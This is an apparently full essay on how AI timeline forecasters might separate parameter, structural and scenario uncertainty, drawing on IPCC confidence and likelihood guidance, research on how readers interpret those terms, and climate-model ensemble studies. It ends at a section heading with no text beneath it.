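# Communicating Disagreement Between Models in AI Timeline Forecasts: What Climate Assessment Offers

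## What a probability distribution over AI arrival dates leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters ask when AI could replace a company's software engineers, while others ask when it will match skilled professionals at nearly all desk work. Since nobody can name the year with confidence, forecasters usually publish a probability distribution, which spreads probability over possible arrival dates and may include some probability that AI never reaches that level.

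A probability distribution over AI arrival dates can be wide for two reasons. The forecaster may trust one account of how AI progresses but be unsure which numbers to put into it. Or the forecaster may have averaged several competing accounts, each implying fairly definite dates, because nobody could show which is right. Scientists who assess climate change face both problems and have found ways to report them separately, whereas AI forecasters have more often merged them.

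### How to read an AI timeline

Forecasters usually present AI arrival dates as a cumulative curve, whose height at any date is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. The curve never falls, because anything that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. The probability of arrival within a given period is the curve's height at the end of the period minus its height at the start.

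An August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a research group that builds quantitative models of AI progress, gives two such points for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC). AC means AI that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers instead. With one forecaster's inputs, the group's model put the chance of AC at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That leaves nearly 20% for the five years in between and a little over 10% for later or never.

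The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. Many timelines have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most probable date before the median. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which the curve crosses 10% and 90%, so the range between them holds the middle 80% of the probability. Even a forecaster with perfectly judged ranges should expect one outcome in five to fall outside them.

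Each of these figures depends on how the forecaster treats the possibility that AI never arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Conditional on that agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come in the late 2050s rather than in 2050. These figures are rough, since medians of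 two separate questions do not multiply exactly. Because the overall chance reaches only 80% by 2100, the distribution has no 90th percentile this century.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Much of the practice of reporting what underlies such curves comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created it in 1988, and it has 195 members. Volunteer experts in three working groups (physical science, impacts and adaptation, mitigation) assess published literature rather than conduct research for the IPCC, and grade their findings on fixed scales of confidence and likelihood. The latest assessment report is the sixth, AR6. In October, governments failed for the sixth time running to agree on a timetable for the next reports, according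 to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

The basic distinction comes from statistics and predates AR6. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) splits any model into its structure, which is the assumptions about how known and unknown quantities are related, and its parameters, which are numbers whose meaning depends on that structure.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about θ given S. A global climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, and clouds form at scales smaller than a cell. Modellers therefore represent cloud formation with approximate formulas, and the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007) described some of the numbers in those formulas as "poorly constrained".

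The AI Futures Project has a simple model of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a programmer's work. The model assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate until uplift reaches its level at AC. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and uplift at AC at 20x. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Kokotajlo also names 1.04x as something like a lower bound on present uplift. If only that starting value changes, reaching AC takes almost nine doublings, or about 44 months.

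Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which processes a model should include and how it should connect them. In climate modelling, it covers the choice of grid resolution and the physical assumptions behind the cloud formulas, but not the numbers in those formulas. In AI forecasting, one example is the shape of the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters disagree about how far time horizon will outpace an exponential as effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) increases. The AI Futures Project reports that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. It also doubts whether any finite time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder (AC), which is one reason it now averages three methods.

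Climate modellers explore uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about model structure separately. *Uncertainty*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, describes perturbed-parameter ensembles, which run one model many times with different parameter values, and multi-model ensembles, which compare models built by different groups. Multi-model ensembles sample the possibilities much less thoroughly, because nobody has a list of all plausible structures, whereas a modeller can step through the plausible range of a parameter. The IPCC warned in 2007 that the available models may share fundamental inadequacies whose effects nobody can quantify. Chen, Rojas and colleagues also note in *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of AR6, that the models are not entirely independent of one another.

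Data may not show which model is right either. Draper gives the example of a string of ten yes-or-no observations. Covering every possible probability model for that string takes more than 1,000 parameters, while the standard assumption of independent trials with one fixed success rate leaves only one. Ten observations provide a fair amount of information about the success rate but almost none about whether the standard assumption was right.

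Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about what people will choose to do. In climate assessment, it concerns future emissions. Chen and colleagues set it apart from other sources of uncertainty because emissions depend on societal choices, and AR6's physical science volume projects the climate separately under each of several emission pathways without assessing how likely each pathway is. In AI, the corresponding unknowns include whether governments will slow development. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible". It admits that it had been unclear on this point, and that some of its forecasters had been making that assumption while its published materials implied the opposite. The new dates are probably too early if read as predictions of what will actually happen.

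An old oil-price forecast shows how much these omissions can matter. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Draper averaged the ten models under that scenario, with equal weights, and got a price for 1986 of about $39, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Although it combined ten models, the average gave no weight to the other eleven scenarios, one of which looked rather like what happened, and it left out the error that each model would make even under the right scenario.

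### What happens when forecasters average models

To combine several models into one curve, a forecaster can take a weighted average of their cumulative probabilities at each date:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ wᵢ P(T ≤ t | model i)

The weight wᵢ is the forecaster's probability that model i is the right one, and the weights sum to 1. The result is a mixture, also called a linear pool in the forecasting literature. Analysts often search for the single best structure and then proceed as if they knew it to be correct, which tends to make their ranges too narrow. To correct this, Draper recommends a version of the mixture whose weights combine prior judgement about each structure with its fit to the data. A mixture at least lets doubt about structure widen the forecast.

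What it does with that doubt is visible in the variance. If model i has mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, and m is the weighted average of the means, then

total variance = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The variance of a mixture of models' forecasts is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means. Knüppel and Krüger call the second term disagreement in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*. A published mixture shows only the total variance, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from disagreement.

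In a hypothetical Model A, AI progress speeds up further progress, and arrival is probably close. In a hypothetical Model B, progress faces bottlenecks that take decades to clear.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Model B | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| Equal weights | 42.5% | 55% | 79.5% |
| 25% on A, 75% on B | 23.75% | 35% | 69.75% |
| 75% on A, 25% on B | 61.25% | 75% | 89.25% |

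With equal weights and straight lines between the points, the combined median falls near 2033, while Model A's median is before 2030 and Model B's is around 2047. The probability of arrival by 2033 is 89% in Model A and 11% in Model B, so the combined 50% is the average of two confident and opposite forecasts.

A single model, Model C, could have parameters so uncertain that its own curve runs through 42.5%, 55% and 79.5%. Its published curve would be identical to the equal-weight mixture. A reader could not tell from the curve alone whether it came from one uncertain model or from a mixture of models.

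The variance formula measures the missing information. It is easiest to apply to a yes-or-no question, since a timeline that allows for "never" has no finite mean date. An event of probability p has variance p(1 − p). For arrival by 2030, the mixture of A and B has a variance of 0.2444, of which 0.1038 is the average variance within the models and 0.1406, or 58%, is disagreement between them. The share due to disagreement rises to 65% for arrival by 2035 and drops to 23% for arrival by 2050, where Model B's forecast is the uncertain one. For Model C, this share is zero at every date.

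This matters for anyone who plans to gather more evidence before acting. Suppose Model A gives a 90% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, Model B gives 10%, and the result would not change either model's own figure for 2030. A pass would raise the weight on Model A from 50% to 90% and the combined figure for 2030 from 42.5% to 72.5%. A failure would lower the combined figure to 12.5%. Someone who knows about the two models would know to watch for the test, but the combined curve alone gives no reason to think that a single result could move the forecast so far.

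Changing the weights can also shift the combined forecast, even without new evidence. Raising Model A's weight from 25% to 75% moves the probability of arrival by 2030 from about 24% to 61%, and the median from the early 2040s to before 2030. Two forecasters could agree on everything each model implies, differ only on which model is more believable, and still publish curves that appear to show a disagreement about the pace of AI.

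Disagreement arguably should not widen the forecast at all. Knüppel and Krüger consider forecasters who each see different evidence and judge their own uncertainty correctly. Averaging their central estimates cancels some error, so the combined forecast should be more certain than the typical individual one. The mixture is less certain than the typical individual forecast, and it overstates the variance by twice the expected disagreement. They propose shifting every distribution to the common mean before averaging, which beat the ordinary mixture in simulations and on inflation forecasts.

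That works when each forecaster has part of the relevant information and there is a long record for checking whose variances are about right. Knüppel and Krüger allow that the extra width can be desirable when the individual variances are too small. Models A and B are rival accounts of a milestone that will arrive at most once. Shifting them to a common centre would erase their disagreement and leave a narrower curve around a compromise date that neither model supports. Still, the argument shows that even specialists find the width of a mixture hard to interpret.

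Forecasters who cannot settle which model is right could publish the models side by side, give an outer range, grade the evidence behind each model, or decline to assign probabilities to some of the differences. Climate assessors have tried versions of all four, with mixed success. Would any of them give readers of AI timelines something that a single curve cannot, and would it change their decisions?

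## How the IPCC grades evidence and agreement, and how readers understand the grades

The IPCC's four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two measures to attach to their key findings. Confidence is a verbal grade, from very low to very high, for how well founded a finding is. Likelihood is a probability range expressed in a fixed phrase, such as "likely" for 66 to 100%. An AI forecaster who publishes only a probability curve gives readers no grade for how well founded the underlying models are.

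### From evidence to a confidence level

An author team starts with the evidence for a finding, which may include theory, observations, model results, knowledge of mechanisms and expert judgement. The team rates this evidence as limited, medium or robust based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same conclusion, so ten models that share a doubtful assumption provide weaker evidence than ten independent models of good quality.

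The team also rates agreement as low, medium or high, meaning agreement among the scientists who study the subject, not within the team. This can differ from the consistency of the evidence, since three weak studies may all reach the same result without persuading those scientists.

Together the ratings form a grid of nine combinations, with different instructions for different parts of it:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
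|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | Evidence and agreement terms only | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability, if possible |

Mastrandrea and colleagues generally associate more evidence and more agreement with more confidence. They do not assign a fixed confidence level, out of the five, to each combination of evidence and agreement, so two teams may grade the same combination differently. Authors must therefore include a "traceable account" in the chapter for every key finding, explaining how they judged the evidence and agreement. Confidence levels have no percentages attached, and readers are not supposed to treat them as probabilities.

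Combining the ratings for evidence and agreement into one confidence grade loses information. Forecasters might have plenty of data on AI progress but interpret it through rival models, so that evidence is robust and agreement is low. They might also have one small experiment whose result nobody disputes, so that evidence is limited and agreement is high. Both findings could be graded medium confidence, and a reader who saw only that grade could not tell whether specialists disagreed or had little evidence.

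To handle disagreement within an author team, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to decide early which topics call for a description of the range of views and which call for a collective judgement. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, they suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, including uncertainty from competing conceptual frameworks.

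### When authors may give a probability

The likelihood scale has seven standard phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms from AR4, such as "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and the ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full distribution to a phrase when authors have enough information to give one.

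How precisely authors may quantify a finding depends on what they know. If they understand the processes behind a quantity poorly, they should give only the evidence and agreement terms and explain what governs the outcome. If they know whether the quantity will rise or fall, or roughly how large it is, they can usually assign a confidence level. If they can give a range, they should attach a probability to it where possible. They should give the probability of an event, or a full probability distribution, only when their confidence is high or very high.

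IPCC authors need not state their confidence in a finding when it is high or very high, but they should state it when it is lower. A "likely" with no stated confidence therefore implies at least high confidence. Authors should include findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major importance, and they must explain why they included them.

An AI timeline is a full probability distribution, the kind of statement for which the IPCC requires the strongest evidence. A forecaster following the IPCC's rules would either claim high confidence in the distribution or print a lower grade beside it, and would also have to state the assumptions and estimate the role of structural uncertainty. The rules allow authors to present "a set of distributions", so a team that cannot agree on one may publish several.

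IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. In the earlier example, averaging Models A and B with equal weights gave a 55% chance of arrival by 2035, which fits the phrase. But if the forecaster chose equal weights only because nobody could say which model was right, describing the result that way would present ignorance about the models as a moderate probability.

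Authors should also grade conditional findings separately from the conditions they depend on. Engineers may know very well what a metre of sea-level rise would do to a port, even if nobody can say with confidence when it will happen. An AI forecaster could likewise express high confidence in the consequences of a milestone and low confidence in its date.

### How three studies became one published range

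AR6 estimated human-caused warming between the late nineteenth century and 2010–2019 at 0.8°C to 1.3°C, and called this range "likely". *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traces the range to three studies, which gave 90% ranges of 0.89°C to 1.17°C (Ribes and colleagues), 0.92°C to 1.30°C (Gillett and colleagues) and 0.94°C to 1.22°C (Haustein and colleagues).

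The IPCC authors chose the narrowest range, in steps of a tenth of a degree, that contained all three. The range runs from 0.8 to 1.3 because the lowest figure was 0.89 and the highest was 1.30. The same procedure reproduces the published ranges for three earlier periods.

The authors then called the range only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, rather than "very likely", even though it was wide enough to contain three separate 90% ranges. The weaker phrase leaves room for errors that all three studies might share. In the corresponding AR4 chapter, the authors had openly lowered their likelihoods for this kind of reason, though they did not say by how much.

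Unlike a mixture, this method needs no weights, so nobody had to decide how probable it was that Gillett's method was better than Ribes's. But the published range doesn't show where the studies agree most, and a single outlying study can widen it. That does little harm here because the three studies' results overlap heavily. Applied to Models A and B, the method would give a range of 5 to 80% for arrival by 2030.

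It is harder to say what kind of probability "likely" refers to in this finding, because the range combines results from two kinds of statistics and no longer has the meaning that either would give it. Ribes and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, in which a 90% range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand. Gillett and colleagues used classical statistics, in which 90% of the ranges the method produced over many repetitions would contain the true value.

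Dethier finds no sign that the IPCC was pooling expert opinions and using the classical ranges as approximations to them, which he considers as a possible defence. He argues instead that a likelihood is a score for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence according to the best available method. Such scores can be compared across studies that use different statistics, but their practical implications are harder to judge. Forecasters who average survey answers, trend extrapolations and simulations of AI progress face a similar problem, since the percentages they combine may not all be the same kind of probability.

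Governments still had to approve the finding, as they do every line of a Summary for Policymakers. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022) describes the online session that approved AR6's physical science summary in July and August 2021. In the paragraph containing the warming range, Saudi Arabia objected to calling one cause "dominant" because the word was not in the IPCC's calibrated language. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponds to "likely" rather than "very likely".

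On the IPCC's scale, "more likely than not" means a probability above 50%, but the 50% in that paragraph was a share of the warming, not a probability. Governments approved the paragraph without further changes.

By contrast, Germany asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as fact. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily mask the difference. O'Reilly concludes that some governments use the precise vocabulary to slow the approval of findings or to weaken them. An official assessment of AI timelines could face similar arguments.

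### How the scales developed

In the IPCC's first assessment, only the working group on physical science used uncertainty language. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. They defined confidence levels as probabilities, with "very high confidence" meaning 95% or more and "medium confidence" meaning 33 to 67%. The physical science group introduced its own likelihood scale instead, and the mitigation group used no graded language.

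In 2005, AR4 put all three working groups under the same guidance but let them choose among its scales. According to the working group co-chairs in the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on impacts combined confidence with likelihood, and the group on mitigation used evidence and agreement. Confidence was still defined numerically, with "very high" now meaning at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. Authors therefore had two numerical scales, confidence and likelihood, that could appear to measure the same thing.

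The co-chairs called a meeting in California in July 2010 to revise the guidance. They hoped shared rules would reduce confusion over common words whose meanings vary between disciplines and languages (IPCC, 2010). The following month the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published an independent review of the IPCC with six recommendations on uncertainty.

The reviewers wanted every working group to grade evidence and agreement, as the mitigation group had done, and to explain how it reached its grades. They also wanted authors to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The IPCC responded by removing the numbers from the confidence scale and making evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding. It only partly followed a recommendation to state likelihoods in numbers as well as words, promising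 to display the definitions more often and encouraging authors to give more precise figures.

The framework has changed little since. In AR6 the IPCC presented one framework for the fifth and sixth assessments and cited the 2010 note for details. The seventh assessment is under way, and IPCC (2026) invited experts to review a first draft of its physical science volume between August and October. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a February workshop on assessment methods, still refers to the 2010 note for confidence statements. A steering committee wrote the paper, and the IPCC has not endorsed it.

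One aim of the workshop was to consider how systematic reviews, which search and evaluate literature by a fixed procedure, could strengthen assessments of uncertainty. A preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, makes a similar proposal for research on the effects of past policies. Its premise is that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than on a process that others could repeat. Systematic reviews would make it easier for readers to trace how the studies led to the grade, although someone would still have to decide how much evidence counts as robust.

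### What reaches the summaries

Graded terms have become much more common in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. AR4's summaries averaged 4.3 per page, while those of the two 2019 special reports, on land and on the oceans and ice, had about 11 per page. Confidence levels made up 94% of the graded terms in the land report's summary and more than 98% in the oceans and ice report's.

The separate ratings of evidence and agreement have almost disappeared from summaries. The summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming contains none, and in the 2019 summaries they account for 1.5% and 0.5% of graded terms. These ratings remain common in the full chapters, as do low-confidence findings, which are also rare in the summaries. Policymakers who read only the summary therefore see the merged grade, mainly for findings the authors are fairly sure about.

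In interviews, twelve people who wrote the 2019 reports and two members of the IPCC's leadership explained how this happens. Space in a summary is limited, and authors expect governments to ask why a report includes things its authors are unsure of. O'Reilly reports that one author called choosing findings for the summary a "reality check". This way of editing a summary is understandable, but it works badly for subjects where the main disagreement among specialists is itself an important finding. A summary of AI timelines edited this way might omit the question of which model to believe.

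Most interviewees treated the grid as a conversion table, with a correct confidence level for each pair of ratings. Two disagreed, saying that the evidence and agreement ratings described the literature, while the confidence level was the authors' own judgement. Some teams wrote their sections first and added the grades once they knew which findings would go into the chapter's executive summary. Authors blamed lack of time for much of the inconsistency. The sample was small, and only two of the fourteen interviewees had worked on a physical science report, where likelihood phrases are most common.

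### How authors and the public understand the terms

For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues sent an online questionnaire in 2018 to experts writing the sixth assessment and its special reports. Of these experts, 346 followed the link, although many skipped questions. The questionnaire covered how well they knew the 2010 note, what confidence level they would give to seven of the nine combinations in the grid, and what probabilities they associated with the note's phrases.

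Physical scientists reported following the note most often, with 81% saying they did so always or very frequently, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered the question, so their figure is rough.

The experts broadly followed the grid when assigning confidence, giving higher grades for stronger evidence and greater agreement, with somewhat more weight on evidence. But only 12% declined to assign a confidence level when evidence was limited and agreement low, the one combination for which the note tells authors to use the evidence and agreement terms instead. Experts who are used to giving grades seem to give them even when, under the rules, there is too little to grade.

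Kause and colleagues then tested two likelihood phrases, "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with high and with medium confidence. Every expert saw the four combinations both alone and in sentences from IPCC reports, and gave a lower and upper probability each time. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the range in the note.

| Wording | Answers inside the official range |
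|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

In this part of the analysis, 29% of the 111 experts who named a single discipline gave no accurate answer in eight attempts, compared with 8% of the 39 who named several.

The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. An expert who took "likely" with medium confidence to mean 60 to 80% was marked wrong because 60% is below the 66% minimum for "likely". Yet lowering the bottom of the range may be a sensible response to weaker evidence. The confidence label was supposed to describe the evidence, but it also changed the probability experts read into the phrase. With medium confidence, their ranges grew by about 3.4 percentage points on average, and their upper and lower bounds moved towards 50%.

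This is a reason for AI forecasters to be careful about adding a confidence grade to a probability. Readers who see "80% by 2035, medium confidence" may mentally lower the 80%. If the forecaster had already lowered it to allow for errors in the model, the same doubt would count twice.

Lay readers have trouble with the phrases too. David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to translate IPCC phrases into numbers. Kause and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that people agree less about what a phrase means when they read it in a sentence from a report than when they see it alone. Readers also tend to interpret the phrases to fit what they already believe about the subject. Mastrandrea and colleagues had noted that readers may adjust the meaning of a phrase to the seriousness of the outcome, so "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for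 a catastrophe than for a cold summer.

Budescu's work suggests printing the percentages beside the phrase every time, instead of relying on a table elsewhere in the report. This can reduce the differences between readers' estimates and keep them from drifting towards the middle. It could also help specialists. Kause and colleagues give "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% in one passage and "very likely" as 66–100% in another, but the official ranges are 0–1% and 90–100%. AI forecasters who publish curves already give numbers, so they have little reason to adopt the phrases.

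These findings do not settle whether telling people how good the evidence is changes their trust or their decisions. To test that, researchers would need to give people the same forecast with different grades attached and record how much they trusted it and what they decided. One IPCC author complained in the survey that uncertainty statements had "undermined the findings for the general public and media", but that is one person's impression. Kause and colleagues call for research on how the public perceives both scales.

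### Whether confidence and likelihood overlap

Authors disagree on how the likelihood and confidence scales relate. Some treat them as interchangeable, using likelihood for numerical evidence and confidence for everything else. Others treat confidence as a separate judgement about how far to trust the likelihood. Readers cannot always tell which approach a given sentence follows.

Critics also object in principle that if a probability expresses a degree of belief, it should already include any doubts about the models behind it. Someone who thinks that a model giving 90% may be badly wrong should assign a probability below 90%. A separate confidence grade would then add nothing, or would lead readers to discount the number again.

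The usual reply is that two equal probabilities can rest on very different evidence. The average of Models A and B, a 42.5% chance of arrival by 2030, could change a lot after one test result. Another forecaster might reach 42.5% from a long, stable record, and no single result would change that estimate much. A confidence grade can signal this difference, but it doesn't show what new evidence to look for or how far the probability might move.

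Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to keep the scales separate by expressing confidence only in words and treating it as a precondition for likelihood. That removed the duplicate percentages, but sentences that use both scales can still be puzzling. Dethier quotes AR5, which rated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It called 1.5°C to 4.5°C "likely", with high confidence, and more than 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence.

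If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, then at most 34% can lie above 6°C, and this conclusion should have the same high confidence as the statement it follows from. So the authors appear to have had both high and medium confidence about warming above 6°C. That looks like a contradiction if confidence is a grade for the outcome.

The contradiction disappears if confidence is a grade for the probability range. The authors could have strong evidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C was no more than about a third, and weaker evidence that it was below a tenth. Some philosophers of science have proposed that the IPCC adopt this reading, under which authors can gain confidence by giving a wider range. With only Models A and B, a forecaster could report a 5 to 80% chance of arrival by 2030 more confidently than a 42.5% chance, because the range does not depend on how the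 forecaster weights the models.

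## Climate sensitivity: combining models that differ in structure

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled and stayed doubled. Nobody can run that experiment, so scientists infer the number from models and indirect evidence. In 1979 a US panel led by Jule Charney proposed a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C but did not say how probable it was. AR5's "likely" range was still the same in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and narrows the range, mainly by raising its lower end.

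The newest climate models disagreed more about climate sensitivity than earlier models had. Assessors had to decide how much weight to give this disagreement, given that they also had other evidence about climate sensitivity.

### Varying the numbers and varying the model

A global climate model's sensitivity results from how the model represents clouds, water vapour, ice and much else, rather than being set directly. To estimate it, modellers usually quadruple the carbon dioxide in a simulation, run it for 150 years, and extrapolate to the point where the planet would stop warming.

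In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modellers run one climate model many times with different parameter values, but every run uses the same grid and cloud formulas. If those formulas leave out an important process, changing the parameter values won't add it.

The main multi-model ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research groups run the same experiments on their own models. The project's third phase (CMIP3) supplied AR4, CMIP5 supplied AR5, and CMIP6 supplied AR6. The models differ in structure, and each group also chooses its own parameter values. The spread between CMIP models therefore mixes structural and parameter uncertainty, as Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) point out in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. Separating the two would require a perturbed-parameter ensemble from every model,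 and nobody has the full set.

Modellers also run one unchanged model many times from slightly different starting conditions, to see how much results vary by chance. In an example from NCAR, two runs of the same model under the same emissions differ by 1°C in average temperature over northern South America at the end of this century.

Researchers cannot calculate the likely error of an average of 30 climate models the way a pollster would for a random sample of voters, because nobody chose the models at random. Modeling groups borrow code from one another, and some models are modified versions of others. If ten of the 30 used the same atmospheric code, an equal-weight average would give that code a third of the weight, and an error in it would look like a result that ten models had reached independently. All 30 would also omit any process that nobody has thought of or has the computing power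 to simulate. Three AI timeline models that all extrapolated the same time-horizon data would have similar problems.

### How much of the spread comes from the models

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out a way to divide up the uncertainty in temperature projections. They took 15 CMIP3 models, chosen only because each had run all three of the emission scenarios they needed, which gave them 45 projections. They fitted a smooth curve to each projection from 1950 to 2099 and then calculated three variances:

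- Internal variability is the variance of a model's results around its own smooth curve, averaged over the models.
- Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' curves under the same scenario, averaged over the scenarios.
- Scenario uncertainty is the variance between the average projections for the three scenarios.

Total uncertainty in a climate projection is the sum of internal variability, model uncertainty and uncertainty about future emissions. Their shares change with how far ahead the projection extends. For the coming decade, internal variability accounts for 40 to 60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest share almost everywhere, and it exceeds 70% at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, emissions uncertainty is the largest share over much of the globe, though model uncertainty is still larger near the poles.

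Unlike a single range, this breakdown separates model uncertainty, which climate research can reduce, from uncertainty about what governments will decide to emit, which it cannot. Hawkins and Sutton estimated that cutting model uncertainty by 20% would cut total uncertainty by more than 10% in many regions for the fourth decade ahead. Someone planning a sea wall for that decade could reasonably wait for better models, but waiting would help less with planning for the 2090s, when the uncertainty depends mostly on political decisions about emissions.

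The shares depend on what goes into the calculation, however. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so a more extreme scenario would raise the scenario share without anyone having learned anything. The choice of models matters as well, as Lehner and colleagues found when they repeated the exercise with newer ensembles. These are their shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe, with internal variability as the remainder:

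| | 2015–2024 | 2045–2054 | 2085–2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5: models | 14% | 26% | 24% |
| CMIP5: scenarios | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| CMIP5: internal variability | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| CMIP6: models | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| CMIP6: scenarios | 2% | 26% | 54% |
| CMIP6: internal variability | 58% | 9% | 1% |

The largest source of uncertainty in mid-century projections changes from scenarios in CMIP5 to models in CMIP6. This partly reflects real disagreement, since CMIP6 models differ more in climate sensitivity. It is also partly an artifact of the scenario dates, because CMIP5 scenarios begin to diverge after 2005 and CMIP6 scenarios only after 2014, which gives the newer ones less time to separate.

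Lehner and colleagues also tested whether Hawkins and Sutton's curve-fitting method finds disagreement where there is none. They used seven models that modelling groups had run between 16 and 100 times each. They took the runs of one model at a time and treated each run as if it came from a different model. The true model uncertainty was therefore zero, and any that the method reported was chance variation mistaken for a difference in structure. For global temperature, this error peaked at about 10% of the total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, where results are noisier, it reached between 10% and 50%, depending on the model.

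Hawkins and Sutton also caution that they measured how far models differ from one another, not from the truth, and they regard their estimates as lower limits.

### Separating structure from parameters in a simple model

To measure structural uncertainty apart from parameter uncertainty, Cael, Britten and colleagues (2022), in *Climate nonlinearities*, used a model with a single equation, of a kind that economists use to estimate climate damages:

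c × (rate of warming) = F − λT

Here T is the warming so far, F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences, c is the heat capacity of the surface layer, and λ is how much heat that layer sheds per degree of warming. In the standard version, c and λ are constants. The researchers wrote five alternatives. In two, λ changes, either with temperature or with F. In another two, c changes in the same ways. The last adds a feedback that takes decades to act.

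All six versions started with equal weight. Each was run from 1850 to 2020 with many sets of parameter values, and simulations that matched the temperature record received more weight. After this weighting, the version in which λ changes with temperature had a probability of 45%, the highest of the six.

To compare the two kinds of uncertainty, Cael and colleagues took the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the projections:

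u = (range across all six versions ÷ range of the best version alone) − 1

A u of 0 means the other versions add nothing to the width of the range, and a u of 1 means they double it. Under a middling emission scenario, u was 2.0 for temperature in 2100 and 2.7 for temperature in 2300. Under a higher one, it was 2.3 and 4.1. For economic damages up to 2300, u was 2.9 under the middling scenario and 4.6 under the higher one. The best-fitting equation was more likely wrong than right, yet an economist who kept only that equation would have published a temperature range for 2100 about a third as wide as the full one.

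The measure probably does not isolate structural uncertainty completely, because it compares the full range with the parameter uncertainty of only the best version. If some of the other five versions have more uncertain parameters, their extra width counts as structural. Splitting the total variance into the average variance within versions and the variance between them would avoid this.

The best-fitting version implies that the planet becomes less sensitive as it warms, but more complex models generally show the opposite. Cael and colleagues suspect that this version fits well because warming in recent decades was concentrated in tropical regions that shed heat efficiently. They do not expect that pattern to last, and if it ends, the version would underestimate future warming. Even 170 years of observations were not enough to identify the right equation, and AI forecasters have far shorter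 records.

### From the spread of models to an assessed range

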